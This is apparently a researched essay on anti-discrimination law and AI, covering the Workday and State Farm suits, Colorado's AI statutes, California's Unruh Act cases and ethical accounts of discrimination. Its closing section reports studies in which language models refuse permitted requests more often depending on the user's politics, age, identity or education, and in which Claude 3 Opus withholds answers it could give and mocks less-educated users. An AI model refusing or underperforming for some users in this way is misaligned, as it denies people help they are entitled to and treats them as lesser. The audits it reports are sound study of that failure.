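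This list excludes most consumer services. A speaker of African American English who gets wrong answers from a shopping assistant has no obvious federal claim unless somebody intended that result. Some state laws, including California's rule for businesses, generally require intent too. The user who mentions bipolar disorder has a stronger claim, at least if an assistant counts as a business open to the public.

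### Two lawsuits about software

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege under the Fair Housing Act that State Farm's automated tools for processing insurance claims and detecting fraud subject them to more scrutiny than white homeowners. Their evidence included a survey of around 800 Midwestern policyholders, in which Black respondents reported more paperwork and longer waits. In September 2023, a federal judge in Illinois allowed their main claim to proceed under the part of the Act that covers services connected with a dwelling. The judge dismissed two other claims, about making housing unavailable and about real-estate transactions, but allowed the homeowners to refile them. The ruling, which Swisher's 2026 essay still cites, decided only that the allegations were plausible enough for the case to move on to the evidence.

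The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* is a software vendor, not the employer. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, sometimes at two in the morning. In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, accepting that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it preliminarily certified a collective action for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

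In two filings of November 10, Workday opposed separate classes for race, sex, age and disability and asked the judge to decertify the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The disputed features compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and bring past applicants back to recruiters' attention. Workday argues that two companies built these features with different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the case. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027.

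Workday's argument about configuration also bears on the first step. If every employer's settings are different, there may be no single practice whose effects a court can measure. But if most employers keep the default settings, the applicants' case is much stronger, and Workday is better placed than the applicants to know how many employers do. Neither lawsuit has got far enough to test whether the software is necessary or whether a fairer version would have worked.

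### Colorado tries two approaches

Colorado went further than federal law, first in insurance. Its 2021 statute prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, or models built on such data, to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other traits. Under the traditional insurance definition, a price difference is fair if it matches expected costs. Under the Colorado statute, using data that correlate with a protected trait is unfair, regardless of intent, if it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group with that trait and the outcome exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. Insurers must also keep a risk-management system and test for such outcomes. The state applied its governance rules first to life insurers and extended them to car and health insurers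 in October 2025.

Under this statute, an insurer can still charge a group more if the group's losses account for the difference. The statute therefore works more like a limit on unexplained price gaps than a ban on proxies, and it could allow a proxy for race if race predicts claims strongly enough.

The 2024 Colorado AI Act was broader, covering AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and similar matters. Developers and the companies that used their systems would have owed consumers a duty of reasonable care to protect them from algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects every year. This was closer to negligence than to *Griggs*, because a company whose system produced a disparity would not have broken the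 duty if it had taken reasonable care to find and prevent such results. A careless company could have broken it before any rejected applicant worked out what had happened.

Legislators postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 30, 2026, and it never took effect. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it. xAI argued, among other things, that the Act violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to the Act's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

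The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing on equal-protection grounds that the Act, a law against discrimination, would cause companies to discriminate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that the Act would make companies monitor their systems' results by group. Companies would inevitably find disparities and, fearing liability, adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

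This argument was strongest against the Act's diversity exemption, which openly allowed some differential treatment by race. It was weaker against the duty of care, because measuring results by race doesn't treat anyone differently, and neither do some corrections. The discrimination-free premium in the earlier insurance example uses data about groups, but it charges people who differ only in race the same price. The argument would still hold for a company that simply added points to one group's scores.

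No court ruled on these questions. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request to pause the case and enforcement of the Act. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What Colorado kept

The replacement regulates automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in much the same fields. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the tool's part in it. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and may not simply defer to it. Developers must supply documentation on their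 tools' intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data.

The repeal removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk-management programmes, yearly assessments and reports to the attorney general. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes this as a shift in focus from discrimination to transparency. Human review, which the 2024 Act also required where technically feasible, could help a person whose file contains a mistake. It helps much less against a disparity, because a reviewer who looks at one rejected applicant can't see whether the tool rejects Black applicants twice as often as others. The applicant can't see this either, and the statute no longer requires anyone to check for it.

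The right of correction also covers only facts, not predictions or scores, so a person could correct a wrong date of birth but not a wrong estimate of their risk. The statute doesn't cover language systems that only provide information, which will exclude much of what assistants do. Insurers that follow the 2021 statute generally count as compliant.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189, which carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and he may be unable to do so at first. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars him from pursuing violations of the 2024 Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026)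 published draft rules in August and took comments until October 26, and the court's docket showed no request from xAI by mid-November. Companies may therefore start the new year with duties that nobody can enforce. EPIC, a privacy group that supported stronger rules, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removes many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

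### The federal retreat

Colorado changed course while the federal government was abandoning disparate impact generally. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and officials to review pending cases that relied on it. It also directed the attorney general to start repealing the relevant Title VI regulations and to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the disparate-impact standard.

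Disparate-impact liability was easiest to remove under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals, schools and transit systems. The Supreme Court reads the statute itself as covering only intentional discrimination, so liability for disparate impact existed only in agency regulations. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court also held that private parties could not sue under those regulations. Only the government could enforce them, and once an agency repeals its regulations, the government cannot bring the claim either.

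The Department of Justice repealed its disparate impact provisions on December 10, 2025, without asking for public comment. The Department of Transportation followed on June 11, 2026, and the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments have done the same. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services acted on July 24. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of care for older people, concludes that people with disparate impact claims now effectively have no recourse under Title VI. They can still use statistics on outcomes as evidence of intent.

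The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has only proposed changes. In January 2026 it proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed to change its Title VI rules to match the Justice Department's. Deleting the Fair Housing Act regulation would have less effect than the Title VI repeals, because the Supreme Court has held that the Act itself covers disparate impact. The homeowners in *Huskey* could continue their suit without the regulation, but they would lose its detailed guidance on what each side must prove.

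An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue under Title VII and the other statutes in the table. But they lose federal investigations on their behalf, which matter most to people who can't tell that software has disadvantaged them. States can fill part of the gap. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. Since October 1, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Colorado's anti-discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, and SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and user according to fault.

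### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law covers more services and requires more of the defendant. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination by race and sex in both employment and goods and services, but by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. Britain's Equality Act prohibits indirect discrimination in services for most of the traits it protects. The dialect speaker who has no federal claim in the United States therefore has at least an arguable one in Britain.

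The burden of proof also differs at the last step, where an American worker must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but a European defendant must prove that its rule is proportionate. The defendant will struggle to do so if a milder rule would have worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test in 2015 to CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district because it expected people there to tamper with them. Elsewhere customers could read their meters at about eye level. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, brought the complaint. The Court held that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but that the practice could be justified only if no less restrictive method would work and the burden on residents was not excessive.

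The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that British claimants don't have to explain a disparity either. Ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The precedent helps anyone who challenges a model that its developers can't fully explain.

The EU's AI Act adds preventive duties to the older rules on indirect discrimination, somewhat as Colorado's 2024 Act did. The most relevant duties require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, document the systems and provide for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The older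 rules apply in the meantime.

### The argument over intent

The Department of Justice makes its fullest case against disparate impact in its Title VI rule. It argues that an organisation can't know whether it risks liability until it has counted its results by race, and that the safest course is then to change those results. The department concludes that a rule against unintended disparities encourages deliberate discrimination. Executive Order 14281 adds that employers abandon useful tests for fear of lawsuits, so people miss out on jobs that would suit them.

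Employers sometimes behave like this. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the immediate vacancies. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well, because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But *Ricci* weakens the department's argument, because it shows that the law already punishes this kind of overreaction. The Court said an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that all groups have a fair chance. Choosing the second hiring model in the earlier example, before anyone applies, looks more like designing a test than discarding the results.

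Defenders of the doctrine reply that a disparity alone has never been enough to establish liability, because an organisation may keep any practice it can justify if no good substitute exists. The critics have a point, though, when justifying a practice costs more than dropping it. A large company can afford to study whether its test predicts performance, but a small one may find it cheaper to drop the test.

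The executive order also cites the principle that the law should treat people "as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". That principle doesn't obviously support the critics. Duke Power's diploma rule judged workers by the average for people without diplomas, even though some of them were already doing the work well. The remedy in *Griggs* was to test them for the job, which seems to be the only achievable way to treat them as individuals.

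The strongest argument for liability without intent for software is that an intent requirement gives a company no legal reason to check for disparities. Swisher describes a widely used health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending as a measure of need. Presumably nobody wanted that result. Under the *Feeney* standard, a hospital that discovered the problem but kept using the algorithm to save money would have acted "in spite of" the effect on Black patients, and so would not be liable. Under a disparate-impact rule, the hospital would have to explain why it needed to predict spending when it could have predicted illness.

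## Refusing customers as a class, from apartment houses to ChatGPT subscriptions

Most US federal discrimination statutes cover particular areas, such as jobs, homes and loans. The rules on whom a company may refuse when it offers a service to the public, such as an AI assistant, come largely from the states. California's rule matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers have their headquarters there. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act (*Civil Code section 51*) is unusually broad, giving everyone in the state a right to "full and equal" services in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". It lists fourteen traits, including race, sex, religion, disability and primary language. Age is not listed, but several of the cases most relevant to AI assistants are about age.

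### Noisy children and ladies' nights

In 1974 the landlord of Marina Point, an 846-unit apartment complex in Los Angeles County, decided to stop renting to new families with children. Stephen and Lois Wolfson already lived there, and their son, Adam, was born the following year. When the manager found out about him, the landlord refused to renew their lease.

The landlord relied on the generalisation that children are "rowdier, noisier, more mischievous and more boisterous" than adults, which the trial judge accepted as fact. The manager remembered children committing arson, holding batting practice in the hallways and trying to get snacks from the office staff, but did not say what proportion of the children did such things. Nobody claimed that Adam had done any of them, and two neighbours testified that he did not bother them.

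Tobriner (1982), in *Marina Point, Ltd. v. Wolfson*, wrote for the Supreme Court of California that the policy breached the Act even if the generalisation was true. He rejected the trial judge's view that the Act protected only certain classes, because the court had held in 1970 that the listed traits were only illustrations. That earlier case concerned a man ordered out of a shopping centre where he had been talking to a long-haired friend. Tobriner also wrote that the right belongs to each person as an individual. A business may make rules about conduct and exclude anyone who breaks them, but it may not exclude people in advance because their class is more likely to misbehave. Otherwise a hotel could turn away all sailors or all motorcyclists if it had statistics showing that they were more likely to cause trouble. He quoted *Manhart* on true generalisations in support.

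The decision allowed some age limits. Bars and adult bookshops may exclude children because statutes restrict what children can buy there. Retirement housing may exclude younger people because state and federal legislation recognises that older people have special housing needs. A landlord might be allowed to keep children away from a dangerous facility, but may not refuse them a home because of it.

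An assistant that withholds sexual roleplay from minors and leaves the rest of the service open fits this last distinction fairly well. A company that shut minors out altogether would have a harder case, since it would have to show that its whole service is more like a bar than an apartment house. Its advantage over the landlord would be that there is no shortage of assistants comparable to the shortage of housing for families. Tobriner cited studies showing that landlords in many of California's cities excluded families from 60 to 80 percent of rental housing.

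Three years later the court considered prices. Dennis Koire, a college student, had asked several car washes for their "Ladies' Day" price, and they all refused. According to the Daily Journal's *Hindsight 25 Years Ago*, one owner told him to come back in a skirt. Koire had also asked a nightclub for free entry, which he said a radio advertisement had promised to "girls" aged 18 to 21. The nightclub refused and denied running the advertisement, but it held a regular "Ladies' Night", when women got in free and men paid $2.

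The businesses argued that the Act covered only exclusion, and that the discounts were profitable and hurt nobody. The nightclub added that drawing in more women helped men and women mix. Bird (1985), in *Koire v. Metro Car Wash*, rejected these arguments. The Act guarantees equal treatment as well as entry, and profit is no defence, since a hotel might also find it profitable to exclude gay guests. Washington's highest court had upheld a basketball team's ladies' night partly because women were less interested in basketball, but Bird thought the Californian statute prohibited that kind of reasoning. A business may still offer a discount on any condition every customer could meet, such as bringing a coupon or wearing a shirt of a certain colour.

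Bars went on holding ladies' nights anyway, and in 1995 the legislature explicitly banned sex-based prices. Each customer loses little, but the Act sets a minimum award for each violation. The minimum was $250 at the time of Koire's case and is now $4,000, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination at Business Establishments*. A class of 10,000 subscribers could ask for $40 million over a price difference of a few dollars.

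*Wynn v. Monterey Club* (1980), which Bird distinguished, is useful for the case of the user with bipolar disorder. A gambling club had barred a woman who gambled compulsively and beyond her means, harming herself and her husband. The club knew this about her, and an appeals court held that barring her was lawful. An assistant that declines to move someone's savings because of what that person has just written is in roughly the club's position, but if it declines financial tasks for everybody who names the diagnosis, it is refusing a class of customers, as Marina Point did.

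### Income, intent and age

In 1991 the Supreme Court of California limited the Act in two ways. Muriel Jordan, one of the plaintiffs, lived on $698 a month in public assistance. She said she could afford the landlord's cheapest apartment, which rented for $275, but the landlord required an income of three times the rent, or $825. The landlord relied on the generalisation that people below that ratio are more likely to stop paying.

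Lucas (1991), in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV*, upheld the income rule. He reasoned that the listed traits are all personal (where someone comes from, their body, their beliefs), while income is financial. He also reasoned that a landlord has an obvious interest in getting paid, since evictions can take months and charging everyone more to cover defaults would burden the tenants who do pay. Lucas feared that trials about income rules would become disputes between economists, and that landlords could more easily hide racial bias if they had to judge each applicant individually.

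The decision is a little odd next to *Marina Point*, because the court accepted a generalisation about income that nobody had tested, after rejecting one about children that it had assumed to be true. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, wanted a trial on whether the ratio predicted anything. Despite Tobriner's language, then, the Act stops businesses from judging Californians by the averages of certain kinds of group, but does not give them a general right to be judged as individuals.

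The women in *Harris* had also argued that the income rule excluded more women than men. Lucas held that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, although a disparity can be evidence of intent. This makes a claim harder for the dialect speaker. Primary language is a listed trait, but a company whose assistant handles African American English badly has presumably not set out to do so. The main exception is disability, because any violation of the ADA, the federal disability statute, also violates the Unruh Act, without proof of intent.

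The California Court of Appeal considered age again in *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.* (2018). The dating app allegedly charged $19.99 a month for its premium version to customers aged 30 and over, and $9.99 or $14.99 to younger ones. Its market tests had shown that younger users were "more budget constrained", and its lawyers called youth a reasonable proxy for economic disadvantage. The court replied that some people over 30 earn less than some people under 30. *Harris* would probably have protected Tinder if it had asked for proof of income. The law firm Severson & Werson reads the decision as allowing prices based on actual income. Because Tinder used age as a proxy for income, the court applied *Marina Point* instead.

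Earlier California decisions had accepted age as a proxy for income, relying on a remark in *Koire* that children and older people often earn little. One, from 2015, upheld an athletic club's cheaper membership for young adults, but the *Candelore* court declined to follow it. Trial judges may follow either decision until the state's highest court settles the conflict. The *Candelore* court decided only that the complaint, if true, described a violation.

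### Adverts that never arrived

The most relevant precedent for AI assistants is *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2023. Samantha Liapes, who was 48 and had no life insurance, alleged that Facebook had not shown her several insurance adverts because of her age or sex. One went only to people aged 25 to 45, and another only to men aged 30 to 49.

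The generalisation here was that the people most like an advertiser's existing customers are the most likely to buy. Facebook suggested in its training material that an advertiser whose customers were mostly women might exclude men. Advertisers had to choose an age range and sex for each audience, although the default was all adults. A second tool took a list of customers and used age and sex to find similar users. Liapes also alleged that the algorithm that delivered the adverts relied heavily on both traits, even when an advertiser had not asked it to.

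The trial judge had dismissed the case because he regarded the tools as neutral, with at most an unequal effect. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent because Facebook designed and used tools that expressly sorted people by age and sex. Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* reports that the state's highest court then left the ruling in place. The ruling decided only whether the complaint was sufficient.

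The law professor Eric Goldman called the result shocking. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), he objects that the court treated choosing an audience for an advert like selling goods in a shop, and that it overlooked how routinely life insurers price by age and sex. The first objection has more force, because an advertiser has to choose some audience, and a retailer of shaving cream will not naturally think of that choice as turning women away. The second is weaker than it sounds, because permission to quote women a different price does not imply permission to avoid quoting them one, and Liapes alleged that she qualified for the policies.

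For assistants, *Liapes* suggests that intent depends on whether a system uses the trait. Age prediction relies on facts that look neutral, but it outputs an age, and the operator restricts people because of that age. That looks like intentional sorting by age, so the operator would have to defend it with a policy such as child protection. The Act also covers people wrongly perceived to have a listed trait, but courts added age themselves, so it isn't certain that this rule would protect an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager.

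The user who mentions bipolar disorder has a good claim if the operator wrote a rule against people who disclose it. If the model instead learned in training to refuse them, no tool expressly uses the trait, and the user's position is much closer to that of the women in *Harris*. Proof that the operator measured this pattern of refusals and left it in place might help show intent.

### A $5 discount

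In early 2025 OpenAI gave nonprofits 20% off ChatGPT Team, a version for organisations, reducing the price from $25 to $20 per user per month. It publicly excluded religious organisations from the discount, stating on its help page that "academic, medical, religious, or governmental institutions are not eligible".

Holy Sexuality makes video courses for families about biblical teaching on sex. It is a Texas nonprofit whose founder, Christopher Yuan, is its only employee and works from San Diego. He applied for the discount in February and received a refusal in March that repeated the wording of the help page. In May the organisation sued OpenAI and Goodstack, the company that checked applications. Its complaint, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Holy Sexuality v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), takes its name here from the conservative Christian legal group that filed it. The argument was simple: religion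 is a listed trait, OpenAI had named it as a ground for refusal, and the Act covers unequal prices as well as exclusion. Holy Sexuality expected to need six subscriptions for ten years, so the discount was worth

6 × $5 × 120 months = $3,600.

The complaint also alleged that publishing the rule was itself a violation. An earlier decision, *White v. Square, Inc.*, helps that argument. A bankruptcy lawyer had read on a payment company's website that it did not accept bankruptcy lawyers, and had left without signing up. The Supreme Court of California held in 2019 that someone who visits a site intending to use the service, and encounters terms that exclude them, can sue without first becoming a customer.

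OpenAI might have argued that it was sorting institutions by type, and that a rule that treats churches like hospitals and universities shows no hostility to religion. That probably would not have been enough under *Koire*, because a business can breach the Act without hostility. OpenAI could also have questioned whether a Texas organisation may rely on a Californian statute because its one employee applied from San Diego. The parties settled in July, before any court had considered these questions. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *OpenAI about-face* (2025), OpenAI agreed to give Holy Sexuality the discount and to remove the religious exclusion from its policy. The group's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2025) ended the case in August, with each side paying its own costs. Yuan had settled a similar claim against the software company Asana in April.

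The settlement sets no precedent and doesn't establish that the exclusion was unlawful. OpenAI may have settled mainly because defending the rule in court would have cost far more than $3,600, whatever its chances of winning.

The dispute involved no risk statistics. OpenAI's page gave no reason for the exclusion, and nobody suggested that churches were dangerous customers. The case still contrasts usefully with restrictions that a model applies conversation by conversation, because a written rule gives the excluded customer both notice and proof of intent.

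### Where the law runs out

Holy Sexuality sued in federal court but relied only on California law, and it would have struggled to find a federal claim. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on discrimination against customers, covers race, colour, religion and national origin. But it applies to hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places, and an online subscription is probably not one of them. An 1866 statute prohibits intentional race discrimination in almost every kind of private contract.

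No general federal law bans age discrimination. Congress has banned it in jobs for people aged 40 and over, in lending, and in programmes that receive federal money. A private company that charged every American over 60 double for an AI assistant would breach none of these bans.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans disability discrimination by businesses open to the public, but judges disagree about whether it covers a business with no premises. The law, passed in 1990, lists twelve kinds of public accommodation, nearly all of which people then visited in person. In 1994 the federal appeals court for most of New England held that the list isn't limited to physical places, reasoning that it would make little sense to protect people who buy a service in an office but not those who buy it by telephone. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha*, Judge Posner wrote in passing that the ADA covers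 websites. The appeals courts for several other regions, including California, require some connection to a physical place. Domino's website and app met that test because customers used them to order from its restaurants.

Courts have ruled both for and against Netflix on whether disability discrimination law covers an online service with no physical premises. Deaf viewers sued the company over missing captions, and in 2012 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the case proceed. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a similar claim because Netflix's streaming service had no connection to a physical place. A California state court reached the same conclusion about an online-only retailer in 2022.

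The ADA therefore probably does not cover the maker of a stand-alone assistant in its home state, but may cover it in Boston. If a pharmacy chain puts the same assistant on its website to help people use its shops, the ADA probably covers the chain in both places. Where the ADA does not apply, the Californian with bipolar disorder still has some protection under the Unruh Act, which lists disability separately, but would have to prove intent.

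British law readily covers online services. Section 29 of the Equality Act prohibits a provider from discriminating by refusing a service, offering it on worse terms, ending it or subjecting the customer to any other detriment. This wording is broad enough to cover vague answers as well as outright refusals. The Act's part on services does not cover discrimination based on marriage or civil partnership, or age discrimination against people under 18. Providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and must consider what disabled customers in general will need before any of them complains.

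Britain's Equality Act 2010 has many exceptions to its rules on age, including one for checking customers' ages. Another allows concessions for an age group, so Tinder's lower price for people under 30 might be lawful in Britain if it counts as a discount from the usual price. OpenAI's exclusion of religious bodies would have been harder to defend there, because a provider cannot justify direct discrimination by religion. The Act leaves the courts to decide how far these rules apply to a company based abroad.

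The European Union has the largest gap, since its directives on goods and services cover only race and sex. The sex directive also excludes the content of media and advertising, so a European case like *Liapes* might depend on whether the choice of who sees an advert is part of its content. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to add religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but the proposal needed the agreement of every member state and had not obtained it by 2025. National law fills part of the gap. Germany, for instance, prohibits discrimination by religion, disability and age in everyday mass transactions, unless the business has an objective reason.

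| Law on private services | Race | Sex | Religion | Disability | Age | Online-only services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unruh Act (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through court rulings | Yes |
| Title II (US) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| ADA (US) | No | No | No | Yes | No | Courts disagree |
| Equality Act (Britain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 18 | Yes |
| EU directives | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

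### What is wrong with a sound generalisation

Tobriner could reject the landlord's generalisation as a justification without disputing its accuracy, because he could rely on a statute. Anyone who objects on moral grounds has to explain why turning someone away is wrong even when the figures are accurate, and philosophers have offered several explanations.

Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that some distinctions are wrong because they demean people, an idea that also shaped her view of proxies. In her account, to demean someone is to treat them as having lesser moral worth, from a position of some power over them. Whether an act does this depends on its meaning in a particular society, not on the motive behind it or the accuracy of the data. Seating pupils by race may cause no more inconvenience than seating them by surname, but only seating by race demeans anyone.

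An assistant that refuses to help with a spreadsheet because the user has bipolar disorder does badly by this standard. It treats the user as unfit to manage ordinary affairs, a belief long used to take control of money and decisions away from people with mental illnesses. The teen version of an assistant is different, because nearly every society restricts what minors can do and few people find this insulting. For most adults, being given the teen version by mistake is just annoying. But if the software misjudged an adult with an intellectual disability because of how they write, the same error could, on Hellman's account, wrong this user and not the others, because treating disabled adults as children has an ugly history.

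Hellman's account is less helpful when nobody can see the distinction, just as it is for a proxy built from hundreds of obscure facts. If a model gives slightly worse answers to people who have mentioned a diagnosis, and neither they nor the operator notices, it is hard to say what the difference means in that society. Hellman does not require the victim to feel demeaned, but her account depends on the treatment having a meaning that people could recognise.

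Lippert-Rasmussen explains the wrong by its effects. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), he argues that discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it makes people worse off than they should be, with extra weight for those who are already badly off. This account handles invisible restrictions easily, since worse answers do harm whether or not anyone notices. It also asks for numbers. Suppose 1,000 users disclose bipolar disorder and 20 of them are in an episode that endangers their savings. Refusing all financial tasks costs each of the other 980 users 10 in wasted time, and saves each of the 20 an average of 1,000. A narrower rule against large transfers costs the 980 only 1 each and saves each of the 20 an average of 900:

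- all financial tasks: 20 × 1,000 − 980 × 10 = 10,200
- large transfers only: 20 × 900 − 980 × 1 = 17,020

The narrower rule is better, but if the operator could not build it, the blanket rule would be better than no rule, even though it refuses 49 stable users for each one it protects. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would not favor the stable users, because people in an episode are worse off. Anyone who still objects to the blanket rule must object to something other than the total harm.

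The harm account also has difficulty explaining what is wrong with a refusal that leaves the user better off. A user whom one assistant turns away may switch to a rival and get a better answer. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that the policy harms people who do not switch, which is probably true, but that gives the user who did switch no complaint of their own. Under *Koire*, by contrast, a customer can collect the minimum legal award without proving any loss.

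In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can be wrong for three different reasons: it can subordinate people, reduce their deliberative freedom, or deny them access to a basic good. Deliberative freedom is the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as one's race or religion as drawbacks. Basic goods are those a person needs to take part in society as an equal.

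The Wolfsons' case illustrates the last wrong well, because housing is clearly a basic good and most landlords in many cities would not rent to families. Deliberative freedom fits assistants better, since one assistant among several is not a basic good. A user who learns that mentioning bipolar disorder brings refusals will start to leave it out, even when it is relevant, and will have to consider before each request whether the illness will count against them. That burden remains even if the statistic about people with the disorder is accurate. It would be smaller if the assistant reacted only to dangerous requests, since the user could then mention the illness without penalty.

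Moreau's account also covers the dialect speaker, whom the Unruh Act probably doesn't help. She counts it as subordination when people build institutions around one group's needs and leave another group to cope. An assistant that works properly only in standard English makes other speakers rewrite their questions, even if nobody intended or expressed anything by it. But every product suits some people better than others, so to call the mismatch subordination, one has to show that it worsens the lower social standing a group already has. That is easier to show for speakers of African American English than for people who type slowly.

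Holy Sexuality's claim over $5 a month is a hard case for all three accounts. The loss was small, and a rule that also excluded hospitals and universities did not obviously demean Christians or lower their standing. Moreau's idea of deliberative freedom somewhat supports the claim, because the charity could have had the discount by being less religious, so its faith cost it $60 a year for each subscription.

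## Language models that refuse some users more than others

A model can learn in training to refuse some users more often than others. Unlike the charity that OpenAI's published rule excluded, these users have no rule to read, and they can't see what the assistant would have told someone else. Researchers look for such patterns by keeping a request the same, changing only what the user states or implies about themselves, and counting the refusals.

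### The 2024 tests

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They had ChatGPT write five short self-introductions for each invented identity, covering different ages, genders, ethnic groups, political views and favourite American football teams. They placed each introduction before a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as "How do people cheat on tests?" They sent more than 225,000 requests and used GPT-4o to classify which replies were refusals.

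Refusal rates varied most with the user's politics. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative positions 44% of the time when the user was conservative and 76% when the user was liberal. It refused requests for liberal positions 68% of the time when the user was conservative and 40% when the user was liberal. Refusal rates also varied with the user's football team. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans on every kind of request, and it tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters as if they had declared themselves conservative (a correlation of 0.42).

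GPT-3.5 refused requests for illegal or restricted information more often when they came from younger, female and Asian-American users. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on political requests, because when Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions written for the same ethnic group, refusal rates differed significantly between the sets for these requests but not for political ones. Each group had only five introductions, so part of the gap between women and men may come from the details in those ten invented introductions. The researchers also kept only requests that drew inconsistent refusals, so all these rates are much higher than users with ordinary questions would see.

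Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned identities to the model instead of the user, with instructions such as "You are a gay person". Across seven models and 162 identities, refusal rates depended heavily on how the identity was worded. Google's Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On questionnaires about attitudes, GPT-4 refused three times as often when assigned the identity "homosexual person" as when assigned "gay person". Refusing to speak as a Black person is different from refusing to serve a Black customer, and some caution about impersonation may be sensible, but near-synonyms should call for about the same caution. An audit that tries only one label per group may therefore be measuring the effect of the label's wording rather than of the group identity.

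*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) provides the clearest early case of a model refusing questions because of who is asking. The researchers placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.61% of the questions when there was no biography, and almost 11% when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. The model often answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding answers it could give.

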